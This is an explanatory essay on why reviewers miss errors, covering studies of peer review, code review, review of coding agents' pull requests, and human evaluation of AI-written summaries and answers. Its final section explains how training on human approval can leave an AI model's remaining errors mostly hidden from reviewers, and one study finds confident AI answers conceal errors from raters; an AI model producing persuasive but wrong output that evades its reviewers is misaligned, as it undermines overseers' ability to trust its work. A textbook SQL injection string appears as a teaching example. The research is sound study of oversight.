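Small errors are common in papers that have passed peer review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an automatic checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as faulty derivations, wrong calculations and text that contradicts a table. One instance of the model listed possible errors, and another rechecked them and removed apparent false alarms.

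The checker flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 54% of the errors were in mathematics or formulas, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures and 5% in cross-references. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the researchers gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices do not explain all of the increase.

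The researchers examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), but there were so few errors of each type that the differences may be due to chance.

These figures give a rough estimate of the true number of errors per paper:

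4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

The estimate assumes that both rates apply to all 2,500 papers. That is doubtful, because the checker had flagged a potentially serious error in all 60 sampled papers, and the detection rate comes from planted errors rather than natural ones. The researchers themselves also judged the flags and could see the checker's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree.

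Like the counts of impossible means and unsupported citations, this one does not give a detection rate for reviewers. Most of the errors were minor, and reviewers may have seen some of them without mentioning them. The researchers judged that 86 of the 263 confirmed errors could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. One paper, for instance, gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million, and reported training a model on the first 15 million. A reviewer would have to know the dataset or look it up to notice the error. In another paper, a proof assumed that two networks must have the same end points because their combined outputs were equal. A reviewer could find that error from the paper alone, but only by working through the proof step by step.

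## Which defects get past code reviewers?

Programmers routinely read each other's code. On GitHub, a website where many projects store their code, a programmer submits a change as a pull request. One or more other people read it, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for changes. If the project accepts the change, someone merges it into the main version of the program. The review tool highlights the added and removed lines, usually next to a short description, and shows little of the surrounding program.

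Code review looks closer to item-by-item review than refereeing does, because the reviewer can see and comment on every changed line. But she approves the change as a whole, without having to judge each line, and her approval doesn't record which lines she checked.

Programmers call an unusual input an edge case or corner case if it lies at or beyond the limits of what the author had in mind, such as zero, a negative number or an empty list. Reviewers can easily miss these errors because the faulty line is often one that the author never wrote. Suppose employees book their holidays through this function:

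```
void bookHoliday(Employee e, int days) {
    if (days > e.daysLeft)
        throw new Exception("Not enough days left");
    e.daysLeft = e.daysLeft - days;
}
```

If an employee with 10 days left books 4, she has 6 left, and if she tries to book 15, the function rejects the request. But if she books −5 days, the function accepts the request because −5 is not greater than 10. The last line then calculates 10 − (−5) = 15, so she gains five days. Changing the condition to `days <= 0 || days > e.daysLeft`, where `||` means "or", would prevent this.

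Every line does what its author intended, so a reviewer could check each one separately, approve them all and still miss the error. A reviewer working item by item would catch it only if the items included the values that each input can take. An error in an existing line is easier to find by checking line by line. If the author had typed `>=` instead of `>`, the employee could not book all 10 of her days, and a reviewer could find this by testing that line with 10.

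### A missing check and a textbook flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how often reviewers notice a missing input validation check. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not mention security beforehand.

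In the version that 66 people received, the program accepted a negative quantity that benefited the user. The other 80 received a version with a well-known flaw called SQL injection, in which the program pastes whatever the user types into a database query:

```
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

If someone types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of an employee number, the database reads the second half as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every employee's record. Both versions also contained a corner-case bug unrelated to security.

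After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had not found it to look again.

| Planted error | Reviewers | Found in the first review | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 65 (81%) |
| Unchecked negative quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 21 (32%) |
| Corner-case bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 76 (52%) |

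(The paper's text puts the detection rates for the negative quantity at 18% and 40%, but the counts in its tables give 21% and 32%.)

Both security flaws arise because the program trusts what the user types. Braz and colleagues think reviewers found the injection flaw more often because they already knew the attack. The flaw is also recognisable by the quotation marks and plus signs around a query, and one participant reported thinking of injection whenever they saw a database query. The negative-quantity flaw has no such pattern, so reviewers have to think of the attack themselves.

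The warning helps to separate reviewers who had not looked for a vulnerability from those who could not see it. Of the 28 people who missed the injection flaw at first, 13 (46%) found it after the warning. They evidently knew enough to recognise it, and most said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Of the 52 people who missed the negative quantity at first, only seven (13%) found it after the warning. The other 45 knew there was a vulnerability somewhere in 145 lines and still did not find it. Overall, 60 of the 146 participants never found the security flaw in their version.

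Those 60 did not necessarily lack the knowledge. People who never found the negative quantity mentioned a lack of attention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times, and a lack of knowledge or experience six times. Eight had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability. The researchers did not ask anyone what would happen if the quantity were negative. Most programmers could probably have answered, just as most people know that Noah built the ark, so many of the 45 may only have needed to be asked.

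Some of the improvement may have come from the second look rather than the warning, because no group looked again without a warning. But nobody reported the corner-case bug on the second look, which suggests that extra time alone did little. Reviewers who found that bug were about as likely to find the security flaw as those who did not, so there is little sign that reviewers stopped looking after finding one defect.

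### Instructions and checklists

A later experiment avoided the problem of the second look by giving groups different instructions from the start. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, randomly assigned 150 people to four groups and planted two security flaws in the code they reviewed. The program exposed sensitive user data in an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security. Two of these also had to work through a checklist, a general one for one group and a shorter one tailored to this code for the other.

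| Group | Reviewers | Found the exposed data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Eight of the 33 reviewers who weren't given the instruction (24%) found at least one of the flaws, compared with 84 of the 117 who were (72%). Braz and colleagues say the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find one, which is correct for the odds, but the proportion only tripled.

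This is strong evidence that many reviewers miss errors they could find. Reviewers were assigned at random, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the result. Time does not seem to explain it either. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the exposed data, but the instruction still had a large effect after the researchers adjusted for time. Stopping after finding one flaw cannot explain the effect, because it remained when the researchers counted everyone who found one flaw as having found both.

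However, the reviewers without instructions were not necessarily judging the code as a whole. One of them focused on structure, readability and architecture, and a reviewer who examines every line for readability may still miss a security flaw. The results also cover only the two planted flaws, so they do not show whether the instruction made reviewers raise more mistaken objections or overlook more ordinary bugs.

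The checklists came closest to item-by-item review in this experiment, because reviewers had to answer yes, no or irrelevant to each question. They did not significantly improve detection, even when the researchers wrote the questions with these flaws in mind. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true benefit of 20 percentage points. A checklist also could not have prevented some of the remaining misses. One participant saw that the program used MD5, did not know that it was weak, and judged it a good choice.

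Braz and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier research on checklists. In one study, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several other studies found no significant difference.

Reviewers may not realise how seldom they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom worked on software where security matters. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they look for in a review. After the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

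Reviewers who know what to look for can still miss some defects. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that security reviews are not very effective. In that experiment, 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of the apparent differences in skill may have been differences in how readily they reported problems.

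### What reviewers find in everyday work

Records of real reviews show which problems reviewers raise, but not which ones they miss. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. About three-quarters concerned code that worked but was hard to understand or modify. About 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students' were functional defects, which could make the program fail. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar split among more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during reviews, with 75% related to maintainability and 25% to function.

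Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied reviews at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. But of 570 review comments, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. Many of the others were questions about what the change did or why.

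These proportions do not show that reviewers overlook functional defects. Suppose a change has 200 maintainability problems and 20 functional defects. A reviewer who notices 30% of the maintainability problems and every functional defect will report 60 and 20, a ratio of 75:25. Functional defects may well have been scarce in the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, because the programmers had tested it before the review.

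Bacchelli and Bird report that most of reviewers' comments about defects concerned simple logic errors, such as corner cases, and that few concerned design. Mäntylä and Lassenius list missing checks among the defects reviewers found. These findings, like the BMJ results, fit poorly with the idea that reviewers miss details because they judge the work as a whole.

Bacchelli and Bird think the main obstacle to finding defects is understanding the code. To find a subtle defect, a reviewer has to know what the change is for and how the rest of the program depends on it, and the highlighted lines may not show either. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said they need longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. Some also complained that colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy,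 and one senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems.

There is also evidence that review works fairly well. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Boehm and Basili's estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius also found no consistent difference between review and testing in studies comparing how well they detect functional defects. The 60% estimate may not apply to today's lighter reviews, since in older inspections a group often met to go through the code line by line. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, cite more recent research in which parts of a program needed fewer fixes after release if programmers had reviewed a larger share of the changes to them. This is a correlation, and teams that review more may also be more careful in other ways.

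### The size of the change and the order of files

Large changes are hard to review carefully because careful reading is slow. The personal blog Entropic Thoughts gives a rule of thumb, taken from the 2010 book *Making Software*, that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing if she reads no more than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. At this pace, the change in the experiment with the negative quantity would take her just under half an hour. A change of 1,000 lines would take three hours and 20 minutes, well beyond the hour to which the rule applies. If she approves it after 30 minutes, she has either skipped most of the lines or read them more than six times as fast, and she may miss a defect simply because she didn't spend enough time.

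Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) write in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the size of a change, how widely its edits are spread and how the tool presents them all influence how many defects reviewers find. One of the studies they cite, *First Come First Served* (2022), examines the position of files in the list. If reviewers tire or run out of time, they are less likely to find a defect in the last file than one in the first, even when it is no harder to recognise.

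### When an AI wrote the code

Coding agents are AI systems that can write a whole change and submit it as a pull request. They can produce code faster than people can read it, so several recent studies have examined whether human reviewers still check it properly. Their results are mixed.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, mostly during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Many of the other reviews left comments without approving the change or formally asking for revisions. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical size of the code changes under review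 stayed about the same.

In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports that approval rises with experience, by 6.1 percentage points from early to late reviews. It covers the same five coding agents as Yu and colleagues and its figures are very close to theirs, so it may not be independent evidence.

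Yu and colleagues think that habit is the most likely explanation. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds less to criticise writes fewer comments and approves more often. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. The code may well have improved, since developers updated the agents during 2025.

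Agarwal and colleagues studied pull requests from 2,860 projects that used coding agents and found that human review of the agents' changes had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for changes written by people. Projects also seemed to choose what to review based on risk. They merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes.

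These findings are compatible. Projects may have someone look at more of the agents' work while each experienced reviewer objects to less of it. Also, most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues observed came after the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied.

Agarwal and colleagues found that half of the pull requests written by agents received no review comments, compared with 38% of those written by people. Projects also merged agents' changes sooner. In May 2025, they typically merged an agent's change about 20 minutes after it arrived. By early 2026 this had risen to two to three hours, compared with about eight hours for a person's change. These times don't measure how long anyone spent reading the code. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, and they suspect that the pull requests spent most of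 that time in a queue.

It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' merged pull requests, the only person involved was the one who had set the agent to work. That person provides an independent check if the agent is considered the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is considered a tool. Agarwal and colleagues show that whether independent review looks more or less common for agents' code than for people's depends on which definition is used.

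Other studies suggest that reviewers are warier of AI code, at least where mistakes are dangerous. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that projects merged 61.5% of security changes written by agents, 17.7 percentage points less than for those written by people. For other changes, the gap was only 6.2 points. The researchers interpret this as extra scrutiny, but the agents may also have been worse at writing security code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of the agents' pull requests, and review times were similar to those for people's. They merged 54.9% of the accepted ones as first submitted, close to the figure for people's code.

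*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which projects merged larger changes from AI agents less often than smaller ones. This does not mean that reviewers read the larger changes more carefully. Most rejections in that research happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or the code failed automatic tests. In another study the paper cites, most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. A reviewer who finds 1,000 lines too much to read may leave them unmerged, which keeps out any defects even though she hasn't found them.

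None of these figures is a detection rate, because nobody planted defects in the agents' changes or counted those that got through. Agarwal and colleagues cite indirect evidence. Two studies of agents' changes that projects had merged without comment found that code quality did not explain the lack of comments. In other research, developers judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests, rather than whether it was correct. The holiday function would do well by all three standards unless its tests included a negative number.

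## Does judging a text piece by piece find what an overall rating misses?

The most direct way to compare overall ratings with piece-by-piece review is to have people judge the same texts both ways. Researchers who evaluate AI-written summaries, answers and translations have done this several times, mostly to learn which method gives more reliable scores. Overall ratings are more common. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom et al., 2023) found 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries, and in 37 of them the raters judged each summary as a whole.

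### Steadier scores for long summaries

Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods on 120 summaries of roughly 200 words each, some of science fiction stories and some of medical papers. Raters judged faithfulness, which means whether the source document supports everything in the summary. For the overall method, three people gave each summary a single score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 1 to 5 for the medical papers. For the other method, the researchers split each summary into short pieces, usually clauses, and three people marked each piece as faithful or not. The summary's score was the average of these marks:

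F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of pieces, and each mark is 1 if the piece is faithful and 0 if it isn't. A summary with 18 faithful pieces out of 20 scores 0.9, or 90 on a 100-point scale.

Raters who worked piece by piece gave more similar scores. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters of the same summary, in points out of 100. The last row covers medical summaries for which the researchers stopped the AI systems from copying runs of six words.

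| Summaries | One overall score | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

This doesn't show that the overall raters missed errors. Two people who notice the same faults can still disagree about whether a summary deserves 60 or 80, and yes-or-no questions remove that disagreement. Averaging also narrows the spread. If raters misjudge 5% of pieces at random, each gets one piece wrong on average in a 20-piece summary, but their scores have a standard deviation of only about five points. Raters can also agree because they overlooked the same wrong figure. The two methods used different raters, and both methods ranked the human writers and the AI systems in much the same order.

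In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 pieces of human-written story summaries by changing names or adding negations, then mixed them with 50 unaltered pieces. Raters who judged the pieces one at a time were right 92–93% of the time. Nobody rated these summaries as a whole, so there is no comparable figure for overall ratings.

Suppose a reviewer judges every item in the forty-item brief with 93% accuracy, whether the item is right or wrong. The average brief has 0.8 errors. She would catch 0.74 of them but also object to 2.7 correct items, so only about one in five of her objections would be justified. At 41 seconds per item, the median time in one version of the test, this would take her 28 minutes.

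Krishna and colleagues considered having raters judge each name and number separately but decided it would cost too much. A clause with three figures therefore received one verdict, and a rater could still approve it because its general meaning was right.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether raters could save work by judging only a random half of the pieces. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.78–0.89, where 1 means the same order), though the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. This works for comparing AI systems that make many errors, but they warn that it may not suit summaries with very few. If a summary has one error, a random half of its pieces will leave that error out half the time.

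### Which method found more faulty summaries?

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) came closer to counting missed errors. They had AI models write 96 summaries of amateur short stories from Reddit, then looked for unfaithful summaries in three ways.

- Three freelancers judged every sentence. A summary counted as faulty if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they reached a joint verdict.
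- GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three other freelancers considered these before judging the summary as a whole.

The researchers accepted every fault from the first two methods, checked those from the third by hand, and ended up with 60 faulty summaries and 36 sound ones.

| Method | Faulty summaries found (of 60) | Sound summaries flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 (58%) | Not measurable |
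| Researchers, whole summary | 43 (72%) | Not measurable |
| Freelancers with AI suggestions, whole summary | 50 (83%) | 15 (42%) |

The freelancers who judged each sentence agreed closely with one another (0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they missed 25 faulty summaries. Close agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that they have found the errors. The true detection rates are probably lower than those in the table, because all three methods may have missed some of the same faults.

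The researchers found 19 faulty summaries that the sentence-by-sentence method had missed, but they missed 11 that it had caught. This is weak evidence that judging the whole works better, because the researchers had studied faithfulness before, had more reason to be careful, and could learn from one another. Before their discussions, all three had given the same verdict on only 46% of the summaries. The freelancers did not confer, and the two-vote rule discarded any error that only one of them had noticed.

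An earlier trial in the same study makes a fairer comparison. Four freelancers from the same hiring site judged each summary as a whole, and 36% of the summaries were rejected by at least two of them. The rejection rate was also 36% with the sentence-by-sentence method. The two groups may have rejected different summaries, but these results don't suggest that working through the sentences helped freelancers find more faulty ones. The choice of raters mattered much more. When Subbiah and colleagues gave the whole-summary task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, the workers rejected only 3%.

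The errors give some support to the gist explanation. Those that every method caught tended to concern the main events of a story, while those that were harder to catch were often small details, such as a wrong pronoun. Subbiah and colleagues describe some errors as obvious only once someone points them out, which suggests that the raters had the knowledge to recognise them. But all three methods caught one small error, in a summary that says a character gets 15 silver coins for a gold one when in the story he gets three.

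The sentence-by-sentence raters missed other errors because recognizing them required considering the whole story. One summary describes a man who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The story's opening seems to support this, since he asks a woman to be his valentine and says that her heart was his. At the end, he cuts out her heart to eat it. A rater who compares the summary's sentence only with the opening could easily approve it.

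### Doctors who judged the same answers both ways

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in expertise by having the same people use both methods. They took 100 medical questions from real patients, each with one answer by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta's Llama 3.1. Six doctors took part, and three judged each answer. In some sessions the doctors rated whole answers, and in others they rated up to six sentences from each answer separately. The table gives their agreement, again with 1 as perfect. The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

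| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

A doctor can often tell whether a sentence is correct by comparing it with what she knows. Its relevance depends more on the rest of the answer, and doctors agreed about relevance much less when they rated each sentence separately. They agreed poorly about risks with either method, probably because they had to think of warnings that were missing from the answer.

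The high agreement on correctness may partly reflect how few sentences were wrong. Doctors who approved every sentence without reading it would have agreed perfectly. The ratings themselves are more informative. If overall ratings had concealed errors, scores should have fallen when the doctors looked at each sentence. They mostly rose instead:

| Who wrote the answer | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, sentence by sentence |
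|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Bologna and colleagues suspect that the doctors marked down the physicians' answers for being short. These were the shortest of the three on average, and a rater may confuse a lack of detail with a lack of accuracy. If so, the overall ratings contained something like false alarms, which judging each sentence removed. But the sentence ratings may also have been too generous, since an answer can leave out something essential or give two conflicting doses even though each sentence looks fine. Without an answer key, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

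Rating each sentence took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Even if the doctors had found more errors this way, the study could not have shown whether the method or the extra time was responsible. Rating only three sentences gave similar scores and took about as long as rating the whole answer, but like judging half of a summary, it misses errors in the part left out.

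### Marking errors in translations

Evaluators of translations can give each passage a score or mark every error in it, much as Thomson and Reiter's markers did with basketball reports. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on news translations from a 2020 contest between translation systems. They also included human translations and did not tell the raters which ones were human.

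Professional translators marked up to five errors in each passage. The penalty was usually five points for a major error and one for a minor error, but 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to mark. Another group of professionals rated the same passages from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Freitag and colleagues also had the contest's original ratings, which came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The table shows how several translations ranked under each method.

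| Translation | Contest ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German, best machine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese to English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, best machine | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

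(The "best machine" is the one that did best when professionals marked errors.)

The raters' expertise explains most of the change between the contest ratings and the error marking. Crowd workers gave the contest ratings and professionals marked the errors, but professionals who only gave scores also put every human translation first. Comparing just the contest ratings with the error marking would therefore overstate how much marking errors helped to show that human translators were better. Crowd workers seem to have preferred literal translations, which are easy to check, and marked down freer paraphrases that professionals could see were correct.

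Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors showed a wider gap between human and machine translations than simple scores did. This is hard to judge because the two scales have different units. One way to compare them is to divide the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine by the gap between the best and worst machines. By this measure, marking errors did not widen the gap. For Chinese to English, the ratio is 1.9 with the professionals' simple scores and 1.7 with error marking. For English to German, it is about 0.6 with both.

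The methods agreed much less about individual passages, with a correlation of about 0.5. Averages over more than a thousand passages can produce the same ranking even if raters disagree about which passages are bad. The agreement on rankings is therefore little help to someone reviewing a single brief. The study can't show which method was right about each passage, because nobody knows the full set of errors.

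Marking errors gives information that an overall score can't. From English to German, machine translations lost about four times as many points as human translations for mistranslations, but less than half as many for adding content that was not in the original. A developer can use this to decide what to fix, and an author can correct a marked sentence directly.

Judging a text piece by piece doesn't guarantee that the marker finds every error. The harshest of the six professionals who marked Chinese-to-English translations gave 79% more error points than the most lenient, although all had similar workloads. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 further ratings from professionals who mark errors regularly. When two of them ranked the systems on a single document, their rankings correlated at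 only 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. If there were no ties, they would have agreed on which of two systems was better roughly 70% and 65% of the time. Over all the documents they shared, the correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

Riley and colleagues think the raters mostly differed in harshness, with one calling an error minor and another calling it major. They also considered that experts may rarely mark something that isn't an error but vary in how many real errors they find.

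### Confident prose and general impressions

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how much factual errors affect overall ratings of AI answers. One group of crowd workers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked for ten possible faults, marking each yes or no. These included factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

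The people giving overall scores may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and cared more about other things. The estimate also relies on the second group's labels. If that group often missed factual errors, the errors would appear to matter less than they did.

A second experiment showed that the labels were unreliable. Hosking and colleagues told AI models to answer in different styles, had crowd workers look for faults in 1,500 answers, and carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

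| Style | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers contained the most errors and the cautious answers the fewest, but crowd workers reported the opposite. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are rough. Changing the style also changed the content, so the errors in the confident answers may have been harder to recognise. Still, the pattern is strong and suggests that a confident tone makes people less suspicious.

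Individual crowd workers noticed more errors than the gap between them and the researchers suggests. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four people's labels by majority vote and counted a tie as half. If the second experiment did the same and each person noticed 30% of the errors, the combined labels would include only about 22% of them.

The workers' instructions told them to look things up on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read the request and both answers and consider seven possible faults in each. Many probably didn't look anything up. Haste could explain why they reported few errors overall, but it doesn't explain why they reported fewer in confident answers.

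The first experiment included a test of whether a general impression affects judgements about particular faults. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant does not make an answer less true or more self-contradictory, but raters marked these answers as containing more factual errors and contradictions. They had apparently decided that an answer was bad and then assumed that it had other faults too.

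These raters had a list of faults to consider, but it covered general qualities of an answer rather than its individual claims. They gave one verdict on factual accuracy for the whole answer, so they were still using gist-level review. The doctors' ratings give some reason to think that judging each sentence separately reduces the influence of general impressions, since the apparent penalty for short answers disappeared.

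Answering the questions about faults first also changed people's overall scores, which tracked those faults more closely than the scores of people who only rated quality. A reviewer who must give an overall verdict may therefore do better to check the details first, before she has an opinion to defend.

Hosking and colleagues also cite 2023 research on ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, people preferred them to human answers 39% of the time. These percentages don't show how often people preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Today's models also make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

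### What separate checks can miss

A text can also mislead when every item in it is right. Suppose the forty-item brief recommends that a hospital renew its cleaning contract because infections fell from 39 last year to 13 this year. All forty items match the source, but the brief leaves out that the number of patients fell from 3,000 to 1,000. The infection rate was 1.3% in both years, so there is no sign that the cleaning helped.

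A reviewer who works down the list will approve all 40 items. One who asks whether the recommendation follows from the evidence is more likely to wonder how many patients there were. To do this, she has to think about the argument as a whole, though she can still be careful about details.

One remedy is to make a second list from the source. For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had AI models propose the key facts in each source document and asked people to confirm that these were accurate and important. Raters then checked which of the 2,509 confirmed facts appeared in each summary. A list like this would probably include the number of patients, making its absence from the brief easy to see. However, someone has to read the whole source and decide what matters.

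Individual sentences can still be hard to judge after a text is broken up. Lee and colleagues also found that agreement on whether sentences were faithful was 0.78 for how-to articles and everyday conversations but only 0.42 for medical papers, even with software that highlighted relevant passages and suggested a verdict.

Checking items separately can also miss contradictions between them, like those in the clinical trial reports, or a misleading order of true statements. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked it, although each event did happen.

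Zheng and colleagues created thousands of such summaries from books and television scripts and tested automatic checkers on them. They measured how often a checker gave an accurate summary a higher score than a misleading one, so guessing would get 50%. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, got 50.5% when it checked one fact at a time and 64.2% when it judged the whole summary. Neither result is good, and people might do better with either method. But a checker that never compares the order of events can't detect errors in that order. When the researchers added a check on the order, their method outperformed the existing piece-by-piece methods by more than 8%.

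Another weakness is that evaluators average the verdicts, which gives every error the same weight. If one of the brief's 40 items is wrong, the score is 97.5%, whether the error is in a page number or in the figure on which the recommendation depends. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic version of this scoring on AI answers to 6,733 questions. They altered the most important fact in each answer and left the rest almost unchanged. In one answer, they changed the Apache leader Geronimo into a leader of the Sioux. The score fell by only about 5–7%, and it barely changed when they removed the key fact altogether.

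Wanner and colleagues propose labelling the claims that are vital to the question and failing the answer if any of them is wrong. The translators' system of major and minor errors serves a similar purpose. But the reviewer then has to understand the text as a whole to judge which claims matter. Severity is also less of a problem for someone who sees the individual verdicts, because she can see that the failed item is the infection rate.

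Evaluators also have to decide how finely to split a text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites research in which the average number of claims in a biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on how the researchers split it. The paper's own example is a sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. This could be one claim, or three about the medal, the event and the year. If the year is wrong, a reviewer who has to judge it separately must at least consider it. A reviewer who judges the sentence as a whole may remember that the athlete won a medal there and approve the sentence.

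## Does training AI on human approval make its errors harder to see?

If a reviewer approves a text with a wrong year in it, and a developer trains an AI model on her verdicts, her mistake can affect what the model writes afterwards. Training on human ratings (RLHF) discourages the errors that raters notice but does much less to discourage the ones they miss.

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. Ten contain a visible error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten contain a hidden error, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers approve every output unless they catch an error in it.

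| | Before review | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 80 |
| Visible error | 10 | 1 |
| Hidden error | 10 | 8 |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Share of errors that are hidden | 50% | 89% |

Now suppose the developer trains the model until it produces right outputs, visible errors and hidden errors in the proportions shown in the last column. The new model makes about half as many errors, but reviewers would approve 72% of its wrong outputs, compared with 45% for the old model, because nearly all the remaining errors are hidden. Reviewers can therefore approve a larger share of wrong outputs even when the model has improved. Review also becomes less useful, since the first review halved the error rate from 20% to 10%, but a second would lower it only to 7.5%.

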